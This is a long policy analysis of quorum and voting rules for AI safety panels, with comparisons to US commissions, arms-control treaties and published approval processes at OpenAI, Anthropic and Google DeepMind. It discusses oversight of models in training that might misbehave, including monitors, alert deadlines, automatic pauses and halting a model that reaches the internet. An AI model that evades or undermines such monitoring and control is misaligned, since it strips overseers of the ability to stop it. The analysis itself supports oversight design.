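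Dismissed federal employees had a similar problem from 2017 to 2022, when the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears their appeals, had no quorum. Agencies could still dismiss people, who then could not get a ruling. Bednar and Phillips report that an appeals court called the lack of a quorum a "temporary circumstance" and refused to let employees go to court without a decision from the board first.

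An AI safety panel may have the power both to approve new releases and to order a developer to withdraw a model that is already public. If the panel loses its quorum, new releases stay blocked, which protects the public by default, but the panel can no longer order a withdrawal. The loss of the withdrawal power matters more as the number of models the panel has approved grows.

### Delay, and the power to leave seats empty

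Blocking by default is easiest to defend when the block is short and the blocked activity is dangerous, but neither is guaranteed. During its earlier vacancies, the Election Assistance Commission was late in updating its guidelines for voting machines and in accrediting the laboratories that test them. Such delays can leave an older, weaker standard in place. An AI panel without a quorum could likewise delay a model that fixes a security flaw in the one people are already using.

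The default also gives power to whoever fills the seats. A government that cannot persuade a panel to refuse a release can block the release by dismissing members or not replacing those who leave, without having to publish reasons or defend them in court. If the panel's main power is to order halts, a developer with influence over appointments can use vacancies to prevent a halt.

When one body nominates board members and another confirms them, either can keep a seat empty. The president nominated the two FEC candidates in February 2026, but a Senate committee did not send them to the full Senate until 1 December, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*, 2026). Former Republican commissioners had warned that Democrats, who take control of the Senate in January 2027, could hold up the president's nominees "indefinitely" (Greenwood, *Former Republican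 FEC Officials Push Senate to Confirm Trump's Nominees*, 2026).

Letting the remaining members decide would avoid the delay but reward dismissals even more, as the example with two dismissed opponents showed. Bednar and Phillips note that quorums stop a minority from taking decisions that the full membership would reject. They want courts to apply the common-law defaults where a statute does not specify quorum rules, and argue that a dismissal may itself be unconstitutional if it leaves a board without a quorum. A private safety panel has no constitution to rely on, so its founding documents would have to limit dismissals.

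### Deputies, terms and deadlines

A panel can keep the blocking default and make long vacancies less likely by letting members stay after their terms end. FEC commissioners may do so, according to the Congressional Research Service, and members of the Election Assistance Commission serve until a successor takes office. This prevents a vacancy when the only cause would be an expired term. It does not help when members resign, lose their jobs or choose not to stay. A member of the Merit Systems Protection Board retired at the end of his term in February 2025, although the law would have let him stay for another year. Letting members stay also allows the appointing authority to keep a friendly member in place by never naming a successor.

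Fixed terms help only if the authority cannot dismiss members early without good reason. Staggering the terms makes it less likely that several seats fall vacant at once. If the seven terms end in different years, only one member's term expires at a time, and the panel can still reach an approval quorum of four with three seats vacant.

Deputies can cover both absences and vacancies. The panel should appoint them while it is at full strength, because a dispute over who may name a deputy is hardest to settle when members are missing. A deputy for an independent member should be just as independent.

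A deadline for filling a seat needs a consequence if it is missed. The statute governing the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which advises on safety at American nuclear weapons sites, requires reports on some vacancies at least every 90 days until the president nominates somebody. Such reports may embarrass a government, but they do not fill the seat. A panel could instead let its remaining members choose a temporary replacement from an agreed list after 60 days. This would remove the benefit of leaving a seat empty, but it would give more influence to the people who write the list.

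In 2008 Congress also let two members of the CPSC act as a quorum for one year, but only if they were not from the same party, according to the U.S. Code. A safety panel could similarly let a reduced group act for a limited time if at least one member is independent of the developer. But the seats may still be empty when the time runs out, as can happen under the CPSC's ordinary six-month exception.

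Some commissions have prepared for vacancies by relaxing their own procedures or letting a single member act for the whole commission. Bednar and Phillips see a conflict, because Congress seems to prefer rules that protect deliberation while commissions seem to prefer rules that keep them running. On a safety panel, letting one member approve releases alone would defeat the purpose of joint approval and give developers an obvious person to lobby.

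A lone member is much less dangerous with only the power to pause. The nuclear weapons board has a limited version of this arrangement. When it lacks a quorum, the U.S. Code lets its chair, for a limited period and in consultation with another member, start investigations and make safety recommendations. The chair must tell the defence committees in Congress within 30 days that the board lacks a quorum. An AI panel could let any sitting member pause a training run or withdraw a model for two weeks, while still requiring four votes for approvals.

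The emergency power needs a cap on renewals, because otherwise one member could turn a series of two-week pauses into a permanent veto. The policy also needs a rule for what happens if the pause expires while the panel still has no quorum. Sending the case to the deputies is better than letting the run resume or stay paused automatically, because either automatic result gives somebody a reason to keep the seats empty. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or power companies depend on may do harm, so the member may need the option of restricting its use instead.

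### What a wrongful approval and a wrongful delay cost

How long a panel should block a release depends on how likely the release is to be unsafe, how much harm an unsafe release would do, and how much is lost with each week of delay. The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study.

Suppose 5% of proposed releases are unsafe, and an unsafe release does 200 units of harm. Delaying a safe release does one unit of harm a week, and delaying an unsafe one does none. A full panel catches every unsafe release. If the panel cannot meet, the expected harm is 0.05 × 200, or 10 units, if the release goes ahead anyway, and 0.95 units a week if it waits.

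| What happens when the panel has no quorum | Cost of delay | Harm from unsafe releases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The release goes ahead without review | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| It waits two weeks for a full panel | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 |
| It waits 19 months (83 weeks) for a full panel | 78.9 | 0 | 78.9 |
| Deputies decide after four weeks and catch four unsafe releases in five | 3.8 | 2 | 5.8 |

Blocking the release does less harm than letting it through if the wait is shorter than about ten and a half weeks, but almost eight times as much if the panel lacks a quorum for as long as the FEC did. The deputies make more mistakes than the full panel, but are the better choice if the wait for a full panel would exceed about six weeks.

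The result depends heavily on the size of the harm. If an unsafe release does 10,000 units of harm instead of 200, letting a release through causes an average loss of 500 units, and blocking it causes a smaller loss for about ten years. Using deputies who miss one unsafe release in five would then cause an average loss of almost 104 units, more than the 19-month wait. People who disagree about blocking by default may therefore disagree only about how bad the worst case is.

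The calculation also treats the share of unsafe releases as fixed. If developers know that proposals go through whenever the panel has no quorum, they may save their riskiest models for those periods. If the share rises from 5% to 15%, a release without review causes an average loss of 30 units, and blocking causes a smaller loss for up to 35 weeks.

Comparing expected harms favours withdrawing a model that is already public, even when the danger is doubtful. Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 10% chance of a flaw that would do 20 units of harm a week, and that withdrawing a sound model would do one unit. The expected harm is then two units a week if the model stays in use and 0.9 if it is withdrawn. But if withdrawal requires four votes and four of the panel's seven seats are empty, the model stays in use even if all three remaining members vote to withdraw it.

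## How AI developers and joint boards approve runs and releases now

AI developers seldom publish approval rules as exact as the Federal Election Commission's, which by statute needs four votes to use its main powers. Developers' policies usually name the people who decide, but may leave out how many have to agree, what happens if one is missing and who can override them. These omissions don't show that a company's procedure rewards absence, because the company may have an unpublished rule or its managers may wait until an absent colleague can be reached.

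### OpenAI's vetoes over training runs

OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 come closest to joint approval of a training run. Before a frontier reinforcement learning run starts or continues, the training team should write a safety case, an argument from evidence that the risks are acceptable. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 describes the steps that follow. Another employee writes a dissenting report, looking for weaknesses in the safety case and assessing the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. They include the head or vice-president of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

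A single objection is therefore enough to stop a run, however many leaders favour it. The effect of an absence is less clear. Neither 卜 nor 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), another Chinese report on the guidelines, mentions a reviewer who fails to respond. Suppose the chief scientist is on a long flight and has not read the safety case, and the other reviewers have no objection. If the veto is only a right to object, the run goes ahead. But the leaders also have to review the safety case, and if every leader must read it before the review is complete, the run has to wait.

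OpenAI could settle in one sentence whether a reviewer's absence blocks a run. Under the rule "No run starts or continues until every reviewer has recorded a decision", an absence would block the run, while under "A run may continue unless a reviewer objects within 48 hours", the run could go on. Either rule is easy to adopt before a run begins. Once a run is under way, waiting for a reviewer leaves thousands of chips idle, so managers will be tempted to treat silence as consent unless the policy forbids it.

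The number of reviewers with a veto is also uncertain. "Head or vice-president" could mean one reviewer or two, and 凤凰网 presents the three posts as examples. If each reviewer independently objects to 10% of runs, 73% of runs get past three reviewers and 59% get past five. A company can make this rule much stricter or looser by inviting more or fewer reviewers.

One of the reviewers may also be responsible for the run. According to 凤凰网, the research leaders in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the safety case seriously, but they still want their run to succeed. Vetoes handle that conflict fairly well, because a yes from the run's sponsor cannot override an objection from the head of safety. If approval required two yes votes out of three, the sponsor could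 cast one of the two.

Under many approval rules, opponents can stay silent and leave no record of their doubts. The dissenting report addresses this by making it somebody's job to look for objections. However, the dissenter has no vote, and the training team has to respond to them but doesn't have to convince them.

Writing such a report about a colleague's project also takes some courage. In October 2026 three employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed wrote to the board's safety committee and the company's Safety Advisory Group. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni argue in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals and the way OpenAI communicated them had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. They are parties to the dispute, and they deny leaking information to the press. But if staff do fear dismissal, it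 helps that the guidelines assign someone to dissent instead of relying on a volunteer.

OpenAI calls these "initial guidelines", treats rigorous safety cases as something to build towards, and is still writing a framework to codify its practices. The guidelines concern reinforcement learning, so a developer could follow them fully and still start pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, without asking any of the reviewers.

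### Unanswered alerts and automatic pauses

The leaders review a run only occasionally, but a model in training may misbehave at any hour. OpenAI therefore has separate rules for alerts, which are more explicit about what happens when someone does not respond.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes the first version of a monitoring system. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

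This rule treats doubt as a reason to pause the run, but someone still has to pause it. If all three teams miss an alert, the run continues even though nobody has shown that the alert is false. To cover this case, the September guidelines state that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.

The second rule also has a gap, because an engineer can meet the deadline by tapping "acknowledge" and going back to sleep without resolving the alert. The two rules work best together, with the automatic pause covering cases where nobody responds and the 30-minute rule covering cases where people are unsure. A simpler arrangement would be to pause automatically unless somebody records a reason for continuing.

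OpenAI's August description also leaves open whether all three teams have to agree that an alert is false. This decision is a small vote, and its threshold matters. Suppose each team has a 10% chance of wrongly dismissing a real danger, independently of the others, and an 80% chance of recognising a false alarm in time.

| Who must find the alert false | Real dangers that continue | False alarms that cause a pause |
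|---|---|---|
| Any one team | 27% | 1% |
| Any two teams | 3% | 10% |
| All three teams | 0.1% | 49% |

The figures are illustrative, and three teams looking at the same logs would not make independent mistakes. Even so, requiring two teams to agree removes most of the danger and causes fairly few needless pauses. If any one team can dismiss an alert, the research team, which loses most from a pause, can do so alone.

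#### How quickly a run stops

In November 2026 OpenAI described a system that tracks the models running across the company's research computers, including those producing text for training and evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

Reaching that decision can take much longer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something worrying, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to decide whether it is a false alarm. A run could therefore continue for about an hour before the 35 seconds begin. OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, and if its monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically, without waiting for the teams to decide, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports.

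Control Room also stops model output if Control Room itself goes down. Engineers call this design fail-safe. It resembles a required signature, because output continues only while the system is working. The leaders' vetoes may have the opposite default, which would let a model continue when the chief scientist is absent. That difference might be reasonable, since a failed server is quick to restart and leaders are often away, but it would be better for the company to choose it deliberately than to create it by accident when drafting the rules.

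A safety case can also fail after the leaders have accepted it. Under the guidelines, if OpenAI discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, it should immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run. The guidelines also call for a way to trace where a misaligned model's output has gone, such as into another model's training data or grades. Without that tracing, stopping one run might not undo much of the model's effect on others.

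卜's account includes no rule for who decides whether to resume after a pause. The engineer who finally answers the alert could decide, or the leaders might have to review the safety case again. A new review puts the burden on those who want the run to continue, while leaving the decision to the engineer lets one person reverse a precaution that was supposed to work without relying on anybody.

### Who approves an OpenAI release

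Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI's leadership has the final say on releases. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which OpenAI says can range from approving a deployment to asking for further tests or stronger protections. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster", because the leadership may decide without it. A release could therefore go ahead even if no member of the group took part.

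The group has no votes in the sense used for the panel of seven, and it can't stop a release. It approves only threat models, which are accounts of how a model might cause severe harm. OpenAI bases its capability thresholds on these threat models, so the group can influence which safeguards a future model will need.

A finding about a model can also halt development without a vote. If a model reaches the framework's "Critical" threshold, OpenAI has to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the corresponding standard. Somebody still has to decide that the model has reached the threshold, and the evidence may be unclear. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra models might have critical cyberattack abilities. It required the strictest security safeguards for work involving the models and kept many jobs paused until those jobs complied. Some training and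 tests that already met the standard continued.

According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), the company has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it. Missing evidence then has the same effect as evidence of a crossing, much as an absent member has the same effect as a no vote when absence counts as refusal.

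#### What the board can do

OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decisions under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said in a 2024 update that the board's Safety and Security Committee, "along with the full board", could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. It named four members of the committee.

If the committee has to vote for a delay, an absent member helps the release, and so does a tie of two against two.

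OpenAI has not explained how the committee counts its votes. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where section 141 of the General Corporation Law sets a default for board committees. A majority of the committee's members is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. A committee of four therefore needs three members present for a quorum.

This default can produce the no-show paradox. Suppose two committee members attend a meeting and want to delay a release. If a third member, who thinks the model is safe, attends and votes no, the committee has a quorum and orders the delay by two votes to one. If the third member stays away, the committee lacks a quorum and the release goes ahead. Companies can set a different rule in their bylaws or by board resolution, so OpenAI's rule is worth checking, but this example isn't evidence that it has the defect.

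The same section requires every member of the committee to consent to a decision made without a meeting, for example by email. A chair who is in a hurry and asks for agreement by email therefore needs all four members to consent instead of a majority vote, and one member who can't be reached can hold up the decision to delay.

#### Whether newer rules have replaced the framework

It is hard to know which of OpenAI's many safety documents governs a decision. The Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said when announcing it that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks.

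The two frameworks define those risks differently. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A model that might contribute to 200 deaths would fall under only the newer framework.

In August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version. The September guidelines promised a framework but did not include it. In October the dismissed employees still addressed the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee as the bodies responsible for safety oversight. None of this suggests that a new version has taken effect, so the April 2025 version is probably still the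 formal rule for releases, with newer practices added to it.

OpenAI now requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before its public release. An overseer who misses the first review can raise concerns at the second, so a single absence matters less. However, the company has not published a voting threshold for either review, and an objection at the second comes too late to prevent harm the model causes while staff are using it.

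It is unclear what happens if a leader vetoes a run that the chief executive wants. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the leadership makes the final decision, while under the September guidelines each senior reviewer can stop a run. The framework is mainly about releases and the guidelines are mainly about training, but they overlap when a model becomes dangerous during training. If the chief executive can overrule the head of safety, the veto is only a strong recommendation. OpenAI's next framework should specify whether the veto is binding.

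### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under versions 2.0 to 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (October 2024 to May 2025), staff tested a model, and then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decided whether the safeguards were sufficient and whether to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors.

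If both members of a two-person panel vote, a majority of votes cast requires two yes votes, since one against one is a tie. If one member is absent, a yes from the other is a majority of votes cast but not an absolute majority. The policy named the two officers jointly, which suggests that both had to agree, but it set out no procedure for a disagreement or an illness. The board and the trust had a right to notice, which did not give them a vote. Notice does give directors time to intervene if it arrives a few days before the release, not minutes before. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so these versions show how a two-person rule can work but don't describe its current procedure.

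Google DeepMind relies on committees, and one of its 2025 provisions sends some response plans to "appropriate" governance bodies, listing three councils joined by "and/or". If each council independently has an 80% chance of being able to meet in a given week, at least one can meet 99% of the time (the "or" reading), but all three can meet only 51% of the time (the "and" reading).

If one council's approval is enough, it also matters who picks the council, because a team that has already argued with the strictest one can go to another. If all three must approve, each has something like a required signature, and each may also have its own quorum. A plan could then have the support of 18 out of 21 people and still fail because too few members of one council attended. A policy with several committees should name the one that decides in each kind of case, or require all of them to approve and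 set a deadline for each.

### The board that Microsoft and OpenAI shared

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a Deployment Safety Board, with members from both companies, to approve releases jointly because Microsoft was putting OpenAI's models into its own products. The companies have not disclosed how many votes the board needed, whether each company had a veto, or what happened when members were missing.

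The best-known dispute about the board was over a release that apparently never reached a vote. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the joint board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

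OpenAI's directors were slow to find out. According to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in *The Wall Street Journal*, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting and asked about it. Hagey also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the directors that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, it turned out that the joint board had approved only one.

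No quorum would have prevented either problem. A rule for counting votes works only if the developer has to ask for a vote, and a company that doesn't consider a small trial a release may not think it has to ask. A joint policy therefore needs to define "release" to include trials with a few hundred outside users. It should also require a written record, visible to every overseer, of each decision, so that nobody has to rely on the developer's recollection.

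Equal representation can also make the outcome depend on attendance. If each company appoints three members who vote along company lines, every contested proposal ends in a tie, so each company has a veto as long as all its members attend. If one of Microsoft's three is absent, OpenAI wins by three to two, unless the rule requires four yes votes or a majority from each side.

The next table compares the arrangements. It includes the two-person rule from Anthropic's earlier policy.

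| Arrangement | Who decides | What approval takes | If someone is absent | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September guidelines, for training runs | Several senior leaders | No veto from any of them | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for releases | Company leadership | The leadership's decision | The leadership can decide without the advisory group | The board |
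| Anthropic's policy, 2024–25 | Two named officers | Apparently both | No published rule | No voting role for the trust |
| Google DeepMind's 2025 provision, for response plans | One or more councils | Approval by the "appropriate" bodies | No published rule | No published rule |
| Microsoft and OpenAI's joint board | Members from both companies | Not public | Not public | Not public |

OpenAI's rule for the advisory group is the only one in the table that clearly covers absence, and it lets the release go ahead in that case.

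### Outside assessors and the law

Outside experts can now see more of what developers do, but this access doesn't give them a vote. OpenAI's September guidelines say auditors should have enough access to check whether a safety case is valid, but describe no power for them to refuse a run. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, took part in investigating the 2026 security incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, and one of the dismissed employees had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. Such work can produce evidence that changes a decision, but it doesn't stop a release if the leadership reads the evidence and disagrees.

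Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable, drawing on recommendations from the Safety Advisory Group and external experts "as available and appropriate". The decision can therefore go ahead without an outside expert who is unavailable. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that, in all three policies it compared, developers said they intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. Developers have since put some oversight in place, but mostly by letting outsiders review and comment.

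The law does not give assessors a vote either. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company, but it does not specify how many people must approve. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which also rely mainly on published policies and reports and let the company decide how to count votes.

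The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes a little further. Developers that sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and to make a person or group in the organisation, such as a board committee, responsible for overseeing those risks. One executive or a panel of 15 would satisfy the code, which doesn't set a quorum, a required majority or a rule for absent members.

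These laws can still make a developer's own voting rules legally enforceable. In California, a large developer that fails to follow its published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer's framework required four yes votes from a panel of seven for a release, releasing with only three would break the law, even though the state doesn't prescribe a quorum.

This also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because a promise to consult "appropriate" people is much harder to break than a promise to get four votes. Regulators could reduce the problem by requiring companies to answer a few basic questions in their frameworks, including what happens when an approver does not respond, while leaving the answers up to them.

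### Votes in international agreements

Some proposed AI agreements would avoid votes on individual training runs by limiting how much computation a run can use. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI an extreme danger, drafted one in 2025. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24.

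Under a fixed limit, no government has to attend a meeting to stop a large run. The important votes are on whether to change the limit and whether somebody has broken it. Techniques improve, so a run of 10^24 operations may produce a more dangerous model in five years than it does today. If governments have to agree before the limit can be lowered, a government can block the change by staying away, and the unchanged limit becomes less strict in effect every year.

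An AI agreement would need a way to decide on inspections if one government suspected another of a secret training run, and two arms control treaties handle such decisions differently. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can demand a surprise inspection of another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of all 41 council members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, an on-site inspection needs at least 30 yes votes from a council of 51.

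Suppose 25 members attend each council and all of them want the inspection. The chemical weapons inspection goes ahead because nobody has voted against it, but the nuclear inspection is five votes short of approval. Both treaties count votes from a fixed membership, so neither gives an opponent a tactical reason to avoid the meeting. An absence has the same effect as a vote for the inspection under the chemical weapons treaty and a vote against it under the nuclear treaty.

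For AI, the choice of voting rule depends on what the vote would allow. An agreement could let inspections go ahead unless a large majority objects, but block large training runs unless a large majority approves. A government's absence would then favour caution in both cases. Negotiators would lose that advantage if they used the same voting rule for every decision.

### Clauses for a panel of seven

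A developer that wants to avoid these gaps can write its rule in a few lines. The clauses below are for the panel of seven and share three definitions. The panel has seven seats, even if some are vacant. A member is absent if they have neither voted nor declared an abstention when voting closes. If a proposal does not pass, the run or release does not go ahead.

| Quorum | Clause |
|---|---|
| Attendance quorum | A proposal passes if at least four members vote or abstain, and more vote yes than no. |
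| Votes-cast quorum | A proposal passes if at least four members vote yes or no, and more vote yes than no. |
| Approval quorum | A proposal passes if at least four members vote yes, and more vote yes than no. |
| Weak approval quorum | A proposal passes if at least four members vote yes or abstain, and more vote yes than no. |
| Rejection quorum | A proposal passes if more members vote yes than no, and fewer than two vote no. |

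The clauses are so similar that a reader could easily mistake the first four for the same rule. In the approval clause, the words "and more vote yes than no" have no effect at a threshold of four, but they are worth keeping in case the panel later lowers the threshold to three.

Suppose that three members vote yes on a release and three others are away. The seventh, an outside security expert, is on a train and has lost her phone signal. The table shows the result if she stays out of contact and the result if she reconnects in time for the vote.

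| Quorum | She is absent | She votes yes | She votes no | She abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance quorum | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Votes-cast quorum | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Approval quorum | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Weak approval quorum | Fail | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Rejection quorum | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Her absence blocks the release under four of the five clauses, so a developer that tested its policy only on this case might conclude that those four are equally cautious. They differ once she is able to vote. Under the attendance and votes-cast clauses, the release would pass if she voted no, so if she opposes it, she does better to stay absent.

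The approval clause is the only one under which a no vote, an abstention and an absence all block the release. Under the weak approval clause, the member can safely vote no, but abstaining helps the developer. If she abstained because she had once worked for the company, her abstention would let the release pass even though she meant to stay out of the decision. The weak clause would need to say that a member with a conflict of interest counts as absent.

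Under the rejection clause, the release passes in every column because one objection is not enough to stop it. The clause also sets no minimum number of yes votes, so one member could approve a release if the other six didn't vote. Adding "and at least three vote yes" would prevent that. If the panel instead gave each member a veto, as OpenAI's guidelines do for senior leaders, the objector could block the release by voting no, but it would pass if she didn't vote.

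If one of the three absentees had attended and voted yes, the release would have passed under all five clauses, whatever the security expert did. The clauses' wording matters most at poorly attended meetings, where the panel is also least likely to have a lawyer present to interpret it.

The policy should also set the same waiting period after a missed quorum as after a rejection, so that supporters gain nothing by staying away: "If a proposal does not pass, for whatever reason, the developer may submit it again after seven days." For training runs, the policy also needs a sentence saying that each run ends at its next checkpoint unless the panel votes to continue. Otherwise the developer could read "the run does not go ahead" as applying only to runs that have not started.
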